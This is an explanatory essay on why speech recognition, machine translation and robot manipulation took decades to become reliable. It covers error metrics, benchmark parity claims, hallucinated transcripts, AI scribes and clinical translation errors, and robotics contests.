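In 1952 a machine at Bell Telephone Laboratories recognised spoken digits with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy. Yet most people rarely used speech recognition before 2010, according to *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021). For most of that period, a system worked well only if its makers limited the speakers, vocabulary and background noise, and required pauses between words. Engineers lifted these restrictions slowly, because lifting one usually brought errors back.

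### Counting wrong words

Researchers usually score a speech recogniser by its *word error rate*. They compare its output with a correct transcript and count the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the extra words (insertions, I). If the correct transcript has N words, the word error rate is (S + D + I)/N.

Suppose a doctor dictates "She is not allergic to penicillin and takes hydroxyzine nightly", and the software types "She is allergic to penicillin and she takes hydralazine nightly". The software has dropped "not", added a second "she" and replaced an antihistamine with a drug for high blood pressure. Three errors in ten words give a word error rate of 30%.

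Word error rate counts every mistake equally, so an extra "she" matters as much as a missing "not". Three errors in a 1,000-word letter give a rate of only 0.3%, but they could still lead a pharmacist to hand over the wrong drug. In *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), Hannun argued that users care about the share of utterances whose meaning comes out wrong. Typing "let's meet up today" for "let's meet up Tuesday" ruins the message, while leaving out "up" does no harm, yet each counts as one word error. He added that a 5% word error rate could mean a mistake in every 20-word sentence. If errors were independent, about 64% of such sentences would contain at least one.

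### Digits, pauses and quiet rooms

Bell's engineers called their 1952 machine Audrey, for "automatic digit recognition". Time magazine reported that it could recognise a telephone number spoken over an ordinary telephone and flash numbered lights to show the digits. *Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* (Biddulph, Balashek and Davis, 1952) reports that Audrey was 97 to 99 per cent accurate for a single speaker, and that the engineers had to adjust the circuit for each new voice. At that accuracy, between 1 in 15 and 1 in 5 seven-digit numbers would contain a wrong digit. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* gives an accuracy of 90 per cent, at which more than half of the numbers would be wrong.

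Almost two decades later, Threshold Technology was selling the VIP 100, which recognised ten digits and five control words, according to EBSCO. The company hoped to sell it to people who had to record numbers while their hands were busy. In a live test of one digit-entry system, 30 people read out groups of four digits, and the machine got 97.9% of the digits right. At that rate, about one group in 12 would contain a mistake, but the speaker could check each group and correct it with a spoken command.

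In 1969 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" that dismissed the whole field as a waste of money. According to Furui's 2015 article of the same name, Pierce argued that people hear very little of what others say and fill in the rest from what they know. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow a conversation that even fluent foreigners can't. Pierce concluded that a general-purpose recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for several years. One critic of the letter accepted that 95% accuracy on a small vocabulary was not good enough, but predicted that faster computers that displayed what they had recognised might soon be useful for limited tasks.

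In 1971, the American defence research agency ARPA set a more modest target. It wanted a system within five years that could handle connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. The conditions included a quiet room, cooperative speakers and an artificial grammar, according to KubeDojo's *Chapter 32*. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy met the target in 1976. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports that Harpy got 3% of words and 5% of meanings wrong on a document-retrieval task with 1,011 words.

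Harpy contained a network of all the sentences its grammar allowed, and searched for the one that best fitted the sound. The grammar made the task much easier. A sister system, Hearsay-II, got about 16% of sentences wrong with Harpy's grammar and about 42% with a more complex one, using the same vocabulary. Harpy also relied on sound patterns from known speakers. In a separate test on strings of digits, its word error rate rose from 2% to 7% when the engineers used one set of patterns for 20 speakers, half of them new to the system, and reached 11% over the telephone. *A Speaker-Independent Digit-Recognition System*, a 1975 Bell Labs paper, notes that many recognisers did radically worse with a user they had not been tuned for.

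James Baker's Dragon system at Carnegie Mellon first ran in 1974, and he later co-founded a company that sold dictation software under the same name. DragonDictate (1990) had a large vocabulary, but users had to pause after every word so that the software didn't have to find where each word ended. Dragon NaturallySpeaking (1997) removed the need for pauses, but users still had to read passages aloud to adapt it to their voices. Price (1998) wrote in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?* that recognisers did reasonably well for careful speakers in fairly quiet places, but that even minor noise could make them much worse. She still thought them good enough for many uses. A person dictating a letter at a desk could see each mistake and fix it with the keyboard.

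### What brought the errors down

Baker's 1974 system was the first of its kind to treat speech recognition as a problem of probability. Such a program looks for the most probable words given the sound. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the chance that the words would produce the sound, multiplied by how common the words are.

Suppose a customer in a hardware shop asks for "fork handles". The sound fits those words slightly better than "four candles", by 0.6 to 0.4, but "four candles" is 20 times as common in the text the program learned from. The program multiplies each phrase's fit by its relative frequency, which gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "fork handles" and 0.4 × 20 = 8 for "four candles", so it prints "four candles". Favoring common phrases prevents far more errors than it causes, because most people say common things. But it makes errors more likely on rare words, including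 many drug names and surnames.

Pierce was therefore right that a recogniser has to guess from context, but wrong that this takes a native speaker's intelligence, because counting word sequences in large amounts of text provides much of the benefit.

Progress then slowed until neural networks replaced the older statistical models. Switchboard is a set of recorded telephone conversations between strangers that researchers have used as a test since the 1990s. The best word error rate on it was 19.3% in 2000 and still 15.2% in 2004, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015). IBM had reduced it to 8.0% by 2015. A similar change cut errors on spoken web searches from 16.0% to 12.2%, according to *(Towards) next generation acoustic models for speech recognition*.

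*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports how much each advance contributed to Microsoft's system. One network trained on 300 hours of speech had an error rate of 10.0% on Switchboard. Training it on 2,000 hours lowered this to 8.6%, so more than six times as much data removed only about a seventh of the errors. Using neural networks to estimate which word sequences were likely lowered the rate to 6.6%, and combining several recognisers lowered it to 5.8%.

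A year later Microsoft reached 5.1%. From 2000 to 2017, the error rate on these conversations fell a little less than fourfold, or about 0.6 of a nine. It could not have fallen much further, because even very careful human transcribers disagree on 4% of the words in such calls.

Speech recognition therefore became an everyday product with just over one nine of reliability per word. Hannun's examples of daily use are voice searches, text messages and assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Users usually notice a mistake within seconds and can repeat the request or type it instead. Phones can also narrow down what the user might have said. Android's recogniser could use the owner's contact list to identify names, and a map app could favour places nearby. The same error rate would be much less acceptable in a record that nobody checks, such as the transcript of a police interview.

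### Did machines match people?

Microsoft announced in 2016 that its system had reached "human parity" on recorded telephone calls. Xiong and colleagues tested the system on two sets of calls from 2000. In the Switchboard calls, strangers discussed an assigned topic, while in the CallHome calls, friends and relatives talked about whatever they liked.

To measure human accuracy, the researchers added the recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription company without telling it about the experiment. One person typed each segment and a second corrected it. The transcribers heard the same short, separate segments as the machine. Their error rates were 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for the machine. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) later confirmed that the differences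 were not statistically significant.

Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM suspected that people could do better. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they hired three transcribers with good records, gave them the official guidelines and had a fourth check their work. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 times as long as the recordings.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
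|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best human transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's comparison favours people because it uses the best transcriber's score. But even the weakest of the three had an error rate of 7.8% on CallHome after checking, well below either machine's. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that IBM's transcribers did better on CallHome because they could listen to whole conversations, and point out that more transcribers and more time would lower the human error rate again. Microsoft had measured ordinary professional work and IBM had measured very careful work. Both are reasonable standards for different purposes, but on family conversations machines had matched only ordinary professional work.

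Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the recordings used to train the machines. Stolcke and Droppo checked the remaining four and found that the machine did worse on them, with an error rate of 7.5% against 5.9%. However, the human transcribers also did worse on these four, by almost the same margin, so the speakers were probably just harder to understand, though four people are too few to be sure.

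In August 2017, Microsoft's system reached a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, equalling the best human transcriber IBM had tested. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) evaluated the system only on the Switchboard calls, so it did not show whether the system had closed the larger gap between machines and people on CallHome.

The machine's mistakes looked much like human ones. Visitors to a conference tried to tell the two kinds of transcript apart and were right in 53% of 353 attempts, barely better than chance. One error, writing "uh-huh" when a speaker had said "uh", was far more common in the machine's transcripts. It added only about 0.2 percentage points to the word error rate, but if a lawyer asks a witness whether he saw the knife, the same error can turn a hesitation into a yes.

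### What the telephone calls left out

Each person on a Switchboard call had a separate microphone close to the mouth, and most were Americans talking with little background noise. Hannun compared the parity claim to declaring a driverless car as good as a human driver after a test in one town on a sunny day without traffic. In a moving car, noise can have about three times the power of speech. People usually still understand each other, but recognisers of the time got worse much faster than people did as noise increased. Microsoft named noisy rooms, distant microphones and accents as unsolved problems when it announced the 5.1% result.

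Two of the CallHome recordings offer limited evidence of how speech recognition performs when several people share a microphone. In each, a second person occasionally spoke on the same line as the main speaker. The machine treated each line as a single voice, and its error rates for the two extra speakers were 37.5% and 64.7%.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The gap was just as large when members of both groups said identical phrases, so it came from pronunciation rather than unfamiliar wording. The companies have had years to replace these systems, and the figures no longer describe their current products. But they show that a 5% word error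 rate on Switchboard did not guarantee similar accuracy for other users, even in the same country and language.

Researchers have since broadened their tests. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, compares 86 systems on 12 sets of recordings (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, *Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2025). It includes long recordings and five European languages besides English. According to *Position* (2026), the leaderboard's creators wanted to go beyond short English clips, on which scores had become too similar to be informative. In mid-2025, Nvidia's Canary-Qwen led on the English clips with an average word error rate of 5.6%. Its error rate was 1.6% on clearly read audiobooks and about 10% on recorded meetings.

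### Text that nobody spoke

In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that anyone can download. It learned from recordings in dozens of languages and copes with far more varied speech than the systems of 2017. But when a recording contains a long pause or only noise, Whisper sometimes produces a fluent sentence that nobody said, a fault much less familiar from older systems. Pierce's passenger on the noisy train uses context to fill in missing words, and Whisper can similarly supply words even when nobody has spoken.

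In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper. The clips came from AphasiaBank, an archive for research on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) summarises their finding that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence or false claims of authority. Whisper invented more text for speakers who paused for longer, and long pauses are a symptom of aphasia. A service that handled 1,000 such clips a day would produce about ten transcripts with invented text, about four of them potentially harmful.

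Word error rate is poorly suited to detecting invented text. An invented sentence of ten words in a 10,000-word transcript adds only 0.1 percentage points. If a recording contains no speech, the rate can't be calculated, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken. Researchers instead play a recogniser clips without speech and count how often it produces any text. Whisper's large-v3 version did so for 40.3% of clips in a 2025 experiment, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Much of the text consisted of stock phrases like those found in subtitles. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes a list of the most common inventions that software can use to remove them. Such a list misses rare inventions and may delete a genuine "thank you".

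In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tried changing the model's internal signals instead. Before the change, large-v3 produced text for 86.88% of non-speech clips. Afterwards it did so for 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. The starting figure is more than twice the 40.3% found for the same model in the other experiment, so results evidently depend heavily on which noises the testers choose.

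Newer recognisers still sometimes produce text from noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested several on a collection of noise recordings. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. The paper's proposed system did so for 4.5%, but its developers also compiled the test. All these rates would be lower in ordinary use, where most recordings consist mainly of speech.

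### Software that writes doctors' notes

Invented text matters a great deal in medicine, where doctors now use *AI scribes*. A scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and has a language model draft the clinical note. The doctor is supposed to read, correct and sign the draft. Both transcription and drafting can introduce errors. For example, the language model can leave out the patient's chest pain even if the transcript is perfect.

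Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA to use one of two commercial scribes or to work as usual. One product reduced the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no significant difference. Doctors using either product reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". They gave this impression in a survey, and nobody counted errors against the recordings, so it can't be converted into a failure rate per note, and it leaves out any errors the doctors missed.

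Checking a scribe's draft is harder than checking dictation. A doctor who dictates a letter has just chosen every word, so she can spot a wrong one on the screen. To check a scribe's note, she has to compare it with her memory of a 20-minute conversation, perhaps after seeing three more patients. She may notice a misspelt drug name but miss an omitted symptom, because nothing on the page shows that it's missing. Reading every draft closely enough to find such omissions also takes time, and the UCLA figures suggest there is little to spare. If a doctor normally spends an hour a day on notes, a saving of 9.5% is less than six minutes.

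## Why did machine translation take decades to become useful, and where is it still not trusted?

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed them in English. One came out as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The demonstration made the front page of the New York Times, and *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes it as probably the most influential publicity machine translation has ever had. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who led the project with IBM's Cuthbert Hurd, told reporters that machines might be translating in important fields within "five, perhaps three, years".

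### Six rules and 250 words

The computer's dictionary had 250 entries, with word stems and endings counted separately, and no entry had more than two English equivalents. The program used six rules to choose between the equivalents and decide whether to change the word order. The Russian for "major general", for instance, is *general mayor*. The dictionary attached a code to each word, and when the program found the two codes side by side, it printed the words in reverse order. Another rule covered the stem *ugl-*, which can belong to the word for "coal" or the word for "angle". The program checked the ending and printed "angle" for *ugla* and "coal" for *uglya*.

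The Georgetown linguist Paul Garvin chose sentences that these rules could handle. Most of the sixty or so were short statements about chemistry in a few patterns, such as "They obtain iron out of ore" and "Copper is obtained out of ore". There were no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no words for "the" and "a", so Garvin mostly chose sentences that needed neither in English. He also stored each verb as a whole word in the few forms the sentences used, so the program never had to work out a verb ending.

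Hutchins doesn't consider the demonstration a fraud. The program translated the chemistry sentences by rule, and with a bigger dictionary it could have translated more sentences of the same patterns. But reporters preferred to quote the sentences on other subjects, such as "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", and Garvin had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for those.

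Hutchins notes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Dostert also predicted 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is 80 times as many words as the demonstration used, but only about 17 times as many rules. The rules worked by checking neighbouring items, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the dictionary. A dictionary of 250 entries has 62,500 possible ordered pairs, while one of 20,000 has 400 million. Most of these pairs never occur, but a programmer can't tell in advance which ones will need a rule.

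A larger dictionary would not have removed the rules' other limits. They couldn't use a clue five words away, move a phrase across a sentence or choose among three meanings. They didn't even distinguish nouns from verbs. When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 method for a few months and abandoned it.

### The box was in the pen

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology appointed Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1951 to survey the field, and he came to believe that its goal was a mistake. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) bases its argument on a short passage about a boy who finds his lost toy box. The passage includes the sentence "The box was in the pen".

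"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator into French has to decide which, because French uses different words for them. In Bar-Hillel's example, a child is looking for his toy box and finds it, and the passage ends, "The box was in the pen." Readers of English choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, although the passage never mentions size. Many of Bar-Hillel's contemporaries expected a program to settle such questions by looking at enough of the surrounding words, but he pointed out that those words help only a reader who already knows about the things they describe. A program that chose the writing pen whenever "inkstand" appeared nearby would be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" and wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen".

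Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He added that people know far more than anyone could write down. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows endless related facts, such as that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, without storing each one separately.

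Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occurred, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But he concluded that as long as they sometimes occurred, anyone who promised translations as good as a qualified human translator's would have to employ an editor to correct the machine's output. He also warned against judging progress by the number of possibilities a program had eliminated. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that narrowed them down to 80 would have eliminated more than 99% of them, but the reader would still need a single translation. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent never to be achieved.

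Present-day language models routinely recognize that the "pen" holding the toy box is a playpen. That alone is weak evidence, because textbooks have reprinted the example for decades and it has probably appeared many times in the models' training data. But they also handle countless similar sentences that are not famous. They learned much of the necessary knowledge from enormous amounts of text, so nobody had to compile the encyclopedia. Bar-Hillel was therefore wrong that no "existing or imaginable program" could make the choice. He was also wrong to predict that automatic translation of even scientific material would never approach the quality of a qualified translator's work (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

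A less famous part of Bar-Hillel's argument has lasted better. Some researchers wanted to give programs a special glossary for each field, such as chemistry. Bar-Hillel worried that if a Russian word almost always had one meaning in chemistry papers, the program would use that meaning even in the rare paper where it was wrong, and the English sentence would still make sense. An editor who didn't check the Russian would then have no reason to suspect a mistake. Modern systems write much smoother English than anything Bar-Hillel saw, which makes such errors harder to notice.

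### What the ALPAC committee compared

By 1964 the American agencies that paid for most of this research wanted to know whether to continue. They had a committee of experts set up under John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later wrote the letter dismissing speech recognition. *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of this Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), examined the quality, speed and cost of translation from Russian, and how much of it anyone needed.

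One study it drew on gave readers the same Russian documents in three forms: a human translation, the raw output of the US Air Force's machine, and that output after an editor had corrected it. Readers did worse with both machine versions:

| Compared with readers of a human translation | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
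| Physics, corrected output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Correcting the output took away most of the savings. The Air Force's machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, including editing, compared with $40 for its own staff translators and $33 for outside contractors. Another government service, the Joint Publications Research Service, charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts preferred its text. Machine translation was also slow, taking 109 days on average, including time spent waiting for editing and production. Contractors took 65 days plus 1.3 days for every 1,000 words. On those figures, a contractor would finish first on any document shorter than about 34,000 words.

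ALPAC also found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation of all kinds, and had spent about $20 million over ten years trying to automate it. The committee concluded that no useful machine translation of general scientific text existed or was in immediate prospect. It preferred computer aids for human translators. In West German trials, translators who looked up technical terms in the usual way took 66% longer, on average, than those given a computer-printed glossary for the text, and the glossary users made a third fewer errors.

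Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for about two decades. He agrees that the translations were poor and did not justify the money, though he thinks the amount spent on American translation research was closer to $12–13 million. But he finds several faults in the committee's reasoning. For example, the committee printed samples from four systems next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older ones were more readable. The newer systems were translating an ordinary article about space biology, while Garvin had chosen the 1954 sentences to suit his rules. The demonstration had attracted money to the field, but the committee's comparison with it made real progress look like decline.

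The evidence on editing was also more mixed than the committee's conclusions suggested. Of 22 translators who tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six found it about the same. The main text quoted at length a physicist who had disliked the task. Titus (1967) records that research administrators disputed the claim about translator supply within two months of the report's release.

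Hutchins's most serious objection is that the committee considered only American government readers of Russian and overlooked businesses that traded in several languages. Research continued in Europe and Japan while Americans neglected it. The committee also measured demand by what people were already ordering from human translators, which missed people who would read a rough translation if it were instant and nearly free but would never pay a professional for one.

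### Weather forecasts and web pages

Taum-Meteo, the Canadian system that translated weather forecasts from English into French, could be dependable because forecasters use a limited vocabulary and a clipped style, and the subject makes most meanings clear. In a forecast, for example, "front" and "high" have only their weather meanings. Bar-Hillel's problem hardly arises because the system's makers can put the little knowledge it needs into the dictionary.

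The forecasts came to nearly 14,000 words a day. Human translators had about 2,700 of those words left to do when the machine handled 80%, and about 400 when it handled 97%. This arrangement depends on the program detecting sentences it can't translate, which is easier with a narrow grammar. A sentence about a bank loan doesn't fit the pattern of any forecast, so the program can reject it instead of producing a bad translation.

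Free translation on the web has almost the opposite design. It accepts any text, almost always produces a translation, and has no editor to check it. Hutchins notes that one of the four systems in ALPAC's samples was a forerunner of Systran. Its output in the 1960s left many Russian words untranslated and rendered the mice and guinea pigs used in experiments as "meeth" and "sea SVINKI". In 1997 the search engine AltaVista put a much-developed version of Systran on the web as Babel Fish, free for anyone to use.

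The quality was still poor by a translator's standards, but readers needed only the gist, and they had no human translation to compare it with because nobody would have commissioned one. A traveller who pastes in a Portuguese hotel review wants to know whether the guest liked the place. If the translation says that the breakfast was "abundant of fruits", she has her answer, and she can skip any sentence that makes no sense. She can also decide when to trust the translation, and will probably ring the hotel before relying on it for information about wheelchair access.

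Errors later fell for much the same reasons as in speech recognition. From around 1990, researchers replaced handwritten rules with statistics from large collections of translations, and in the mid-2010s they replaced the statistical systems with neural networks.

### Judging sentences and judging documents

In 2018, Microsoft announced that its system had matched people at translating Chinese news into English, not long after making a similar claim for speech. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan and colleagues had bilingual judges score translations one sentence at a time. They claimed parity because the scores for the machine and for professional translators did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

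Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested this claim the same year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with a human translation, both in single sentences and in whole articles. When judging only whether the meaning was right, the translators preferred the machine in 50% of single-sentence comparisons and the human in 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For whole articles, they preferred the machine in 37% and the human in 52%. When judging the quality of the English, they preferred the human translations either way, and by a wider margin for whole articles.

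The translations hadn't changed, so the difference came from how much text the judges could see. Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence. Suppose an article introduces a surgeon as a woman, and five sentences later says only "arrived at the hospital at dawn". A program that translates each sentence separately may supply "he". A judge who sees only that sentence has no reason to object, but a judge who reads the whole article can see that the pronoun is wrong. Reading the whole article also reveals when a program has given one company two different English names. Newer language models can process a whole article at once, which removes one cause of such mistakes.

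### The contests of 2025 and 2026

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest on newly collected texts and now gives whole documents to both the systems and the judges. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems and picked difficult texts where they had enough to choose from. For most language pairs, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and scored it.

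In nine of the 15 language pairs that people judged, the human translation fell below the top group of entries, whose scores were too close to separate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that Google has since replaced, was the best system overall and won in 14 pairs. The contest's languages ranged from Czech, Japanese and Russian to Icelandic, Bhojpuri and Maasai, so the strong results were not limited to two or three of the best-studied ones. As with the telephone transcribers, though, "human" here means one professional translation made for the contest, which a second translator's check might have improved.

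The systems still struggled with unusual spelling and slang, complex sentences, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. Speech was the hardest to translate, probably because most systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained errors. Literary text was the easiest, but the English sample was two chapters of one amateur story.

These scores are averages, so they measure rare, serious errors poorly. The English news test contained 94 passages. Even if a system had translated all of them without a dangerous mistake, the 3/n rule would show only that it makes such mistakes in fewer than about 3% of passages. That limit might be low enough for a newspaper, but not for the maker of a blood thinner.

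For 2026 the organisers planned to have people compare translations directly, and to stop eliminating weak entries on automatic scores alone. Those scores can be misleading. In 2025 a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but did considerably worse with human judges. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) also uses an automatic scoring method to rank the 2026 entries, so its results call for similar caution. Translations that a person had made by correcting a draft had an average rank of 1.3, while those a person had written from scratch averaged 13.3, behind many machine systems. The two kinds didn't cover all the same language pairs, and the method may simply reward polish. If human judges agree with the ranking, it would suggest that editing has become much more useful since translators told ALPAC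 that it was tedious.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also finds that machine translations are now more accurate than the human reference translation. But its rankings of systems changed with the scoring method, because a single score combines accuracy with other qualities. A buyer who needs correct dosages should therefore check accuracy errors separately, in the relevant language and type of document.

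### Instructions for patients

Patients leaving an emergency department may receive written instructions on which pills to take and when to come back. Those who need a translation often can't check it because they don't read the original language. Khoong and colleagues (2019) ran 100 sets of such instructions, 647 sentences in all, through Google Translate. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones contained errors that could have caused significant harm.

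The risk per patient was higher than those per-sentence rates because a typical set of instructions had six or seven sentences. If errors were independent, about 12% of Spanish-speaking patients and 42% of Chinese-speaking patients would have received at least one potentially harmful sentence. The real shares were probably lower, since errors tend to cluster in badly written instructions.

Taira and colleagues (2021) tested more languages by asking volunteers whether Google's translations of common instructions kept their overall meaning:

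| Language | Translations that kept the meaning |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 94% |
| Tagalog | 90% |
| Korean | 82.5% |
| Chinese | 81.7% |
| Farsi | 67.5% |
| Armenian | 55% |

One machine translation into Armenian turned an instruction to take ibuprofen for pain into an instruction to take an anti-tank missile. A patient would notice that something was wrong there, but would be less likely to question a wrong number of tablets.

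Both studies tested software that is now several years old, and current language models probably make far fewer of these errors. The WMT results support that expectation for general text, but they didn't cover hospital instructions and can't show how rare the dangerous errors have become.

In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that required health providers receiving federal money to have a qualified human translator review certain machine translations. The requirement applied when a text was critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy was essential, or when the original contained complex or technical language. Discharge instructions usually meet at least one of these conditions. Federal policy on language access has changed since then, and courts have blocked other parts of the regulation,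 so hospitals should check the current text before relying on it.

Reviewing a translation takes someone who reads both languages well, and a hospital is more likely to have a Spanish translator available than an Armenian one. Staff may therefore be most tempted to hand over unchecked translations in the languages where the software has made the most errors.

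## Why do robots that succeed on video still struggle in ordinary workplaces and homes?

In 2010 a two-armed robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded towels it had never seen before. It picked up a towel dropped on a table, turned it in front of its cameras to find the corners, folded it and stacked it. *Cloth grasp point detection based on multiple-view geometric cues* (Maitin-Shepard et al., 2010) reported success with all 50 of the towels the robot tried one at a time. Each towel took about 25 minutes, and the video that made the robot famous ran at 50 times real speed.

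The robot folded 50 towels in a row, which by the 3/n rule supports a claim that it fails with fewer than about 6% of towels. That claim covers only rectangular towels on a laboratory table. The software looked for corners, so it could not handle a shirt. Working day and night, the robot could have folded about 58 towels a day, which a person taking 30 seconds per towel can fold in half an hour.

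### When somebody else sets the task

Contests are a harder test than videos because the organisers choose the objects. At the first Amazon Picking Challenge, in 2015, robots had to take items from a warehouse shelf without human control. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, surveyed the 26 teams and called the job a simplified version of filling customers' orders. The next year Amazon made the shelves more cluttered. The winning robot picked 9 of 12 items, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016), or 75%, well short of 90% reliability. The other leading robots raised their scores without improving their grip by first setting up a board as a ramp under the shelf, so that anything they dropped would slide into the container.

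DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the finals of a contest for rescue robots in California in June 2015. The robots had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing steps. Of the 23 teams, 19 scored points and 10 earned more than half the available points, according to the robotics site Robohub. *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* (Knight, 2015) reported that only a few robots completed the course and that a doorknob stopped some of the others. One robot fell after getting out of its vehicle and leaked hydraulic fluid. Another fell in the first hours and apparently never recovered, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*.

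Videos of the falls spread widely and made the robots look worse than they were. In the 2013 trials, only three of 16 teams had scored more than half the points, even though the robots had outside power and safety tethers. But people who saw a robot open a door could also overestimate it, because human operators remotely controlled much of what the robots did, as Robohub notes. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes one team's software, which watched for signs of a coming failure, stopped the robot and let an operator decide what to do next.

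### What makes handling objects hard

Unlike speech and translation software, robots have to handle objects, and the result depends on details that their cameras may not show, such as how slippery a wet glass is. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded the warehouse robot company Ambi Robotics, writes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Goldberg explains that simulators work well for robots that fly or walk but are unreliable for handling objects. They would have to reproduce friction and tiny changes of shape that engineers can hardly measure. A team therefore can't count on simulation to supply the rare cases it hasn't met in reality.

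Soft objects add to the number of cases a robot must handle. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who compares a wooden block, which rests on one of six sides, with a towel, which can bunch up in countless ways. Transparent objects are hard for robots to detect. Many robots measure distance by projecting infrared light and detecting its reflection, but the light can pass through a drinking glass, so the robot measures the distance to the shelf behind it.

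The robot's body also changes. A gripper that makes 600 picks an hour around the clock closes more than five million times a year, and as its pads wear smooth it may start dropping things it used to hold. Brooks says nobody has yet built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Most robot hands are still either suction cups or two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s.

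Small errors can also lead to larger ones. Many robots learn from recordings of people steering them through a task. These people make few mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to correct one. If a robot grasps a cup a centimetre too low, its cameras show a scene unlike those in its training, and its next movement is likely to be worse.

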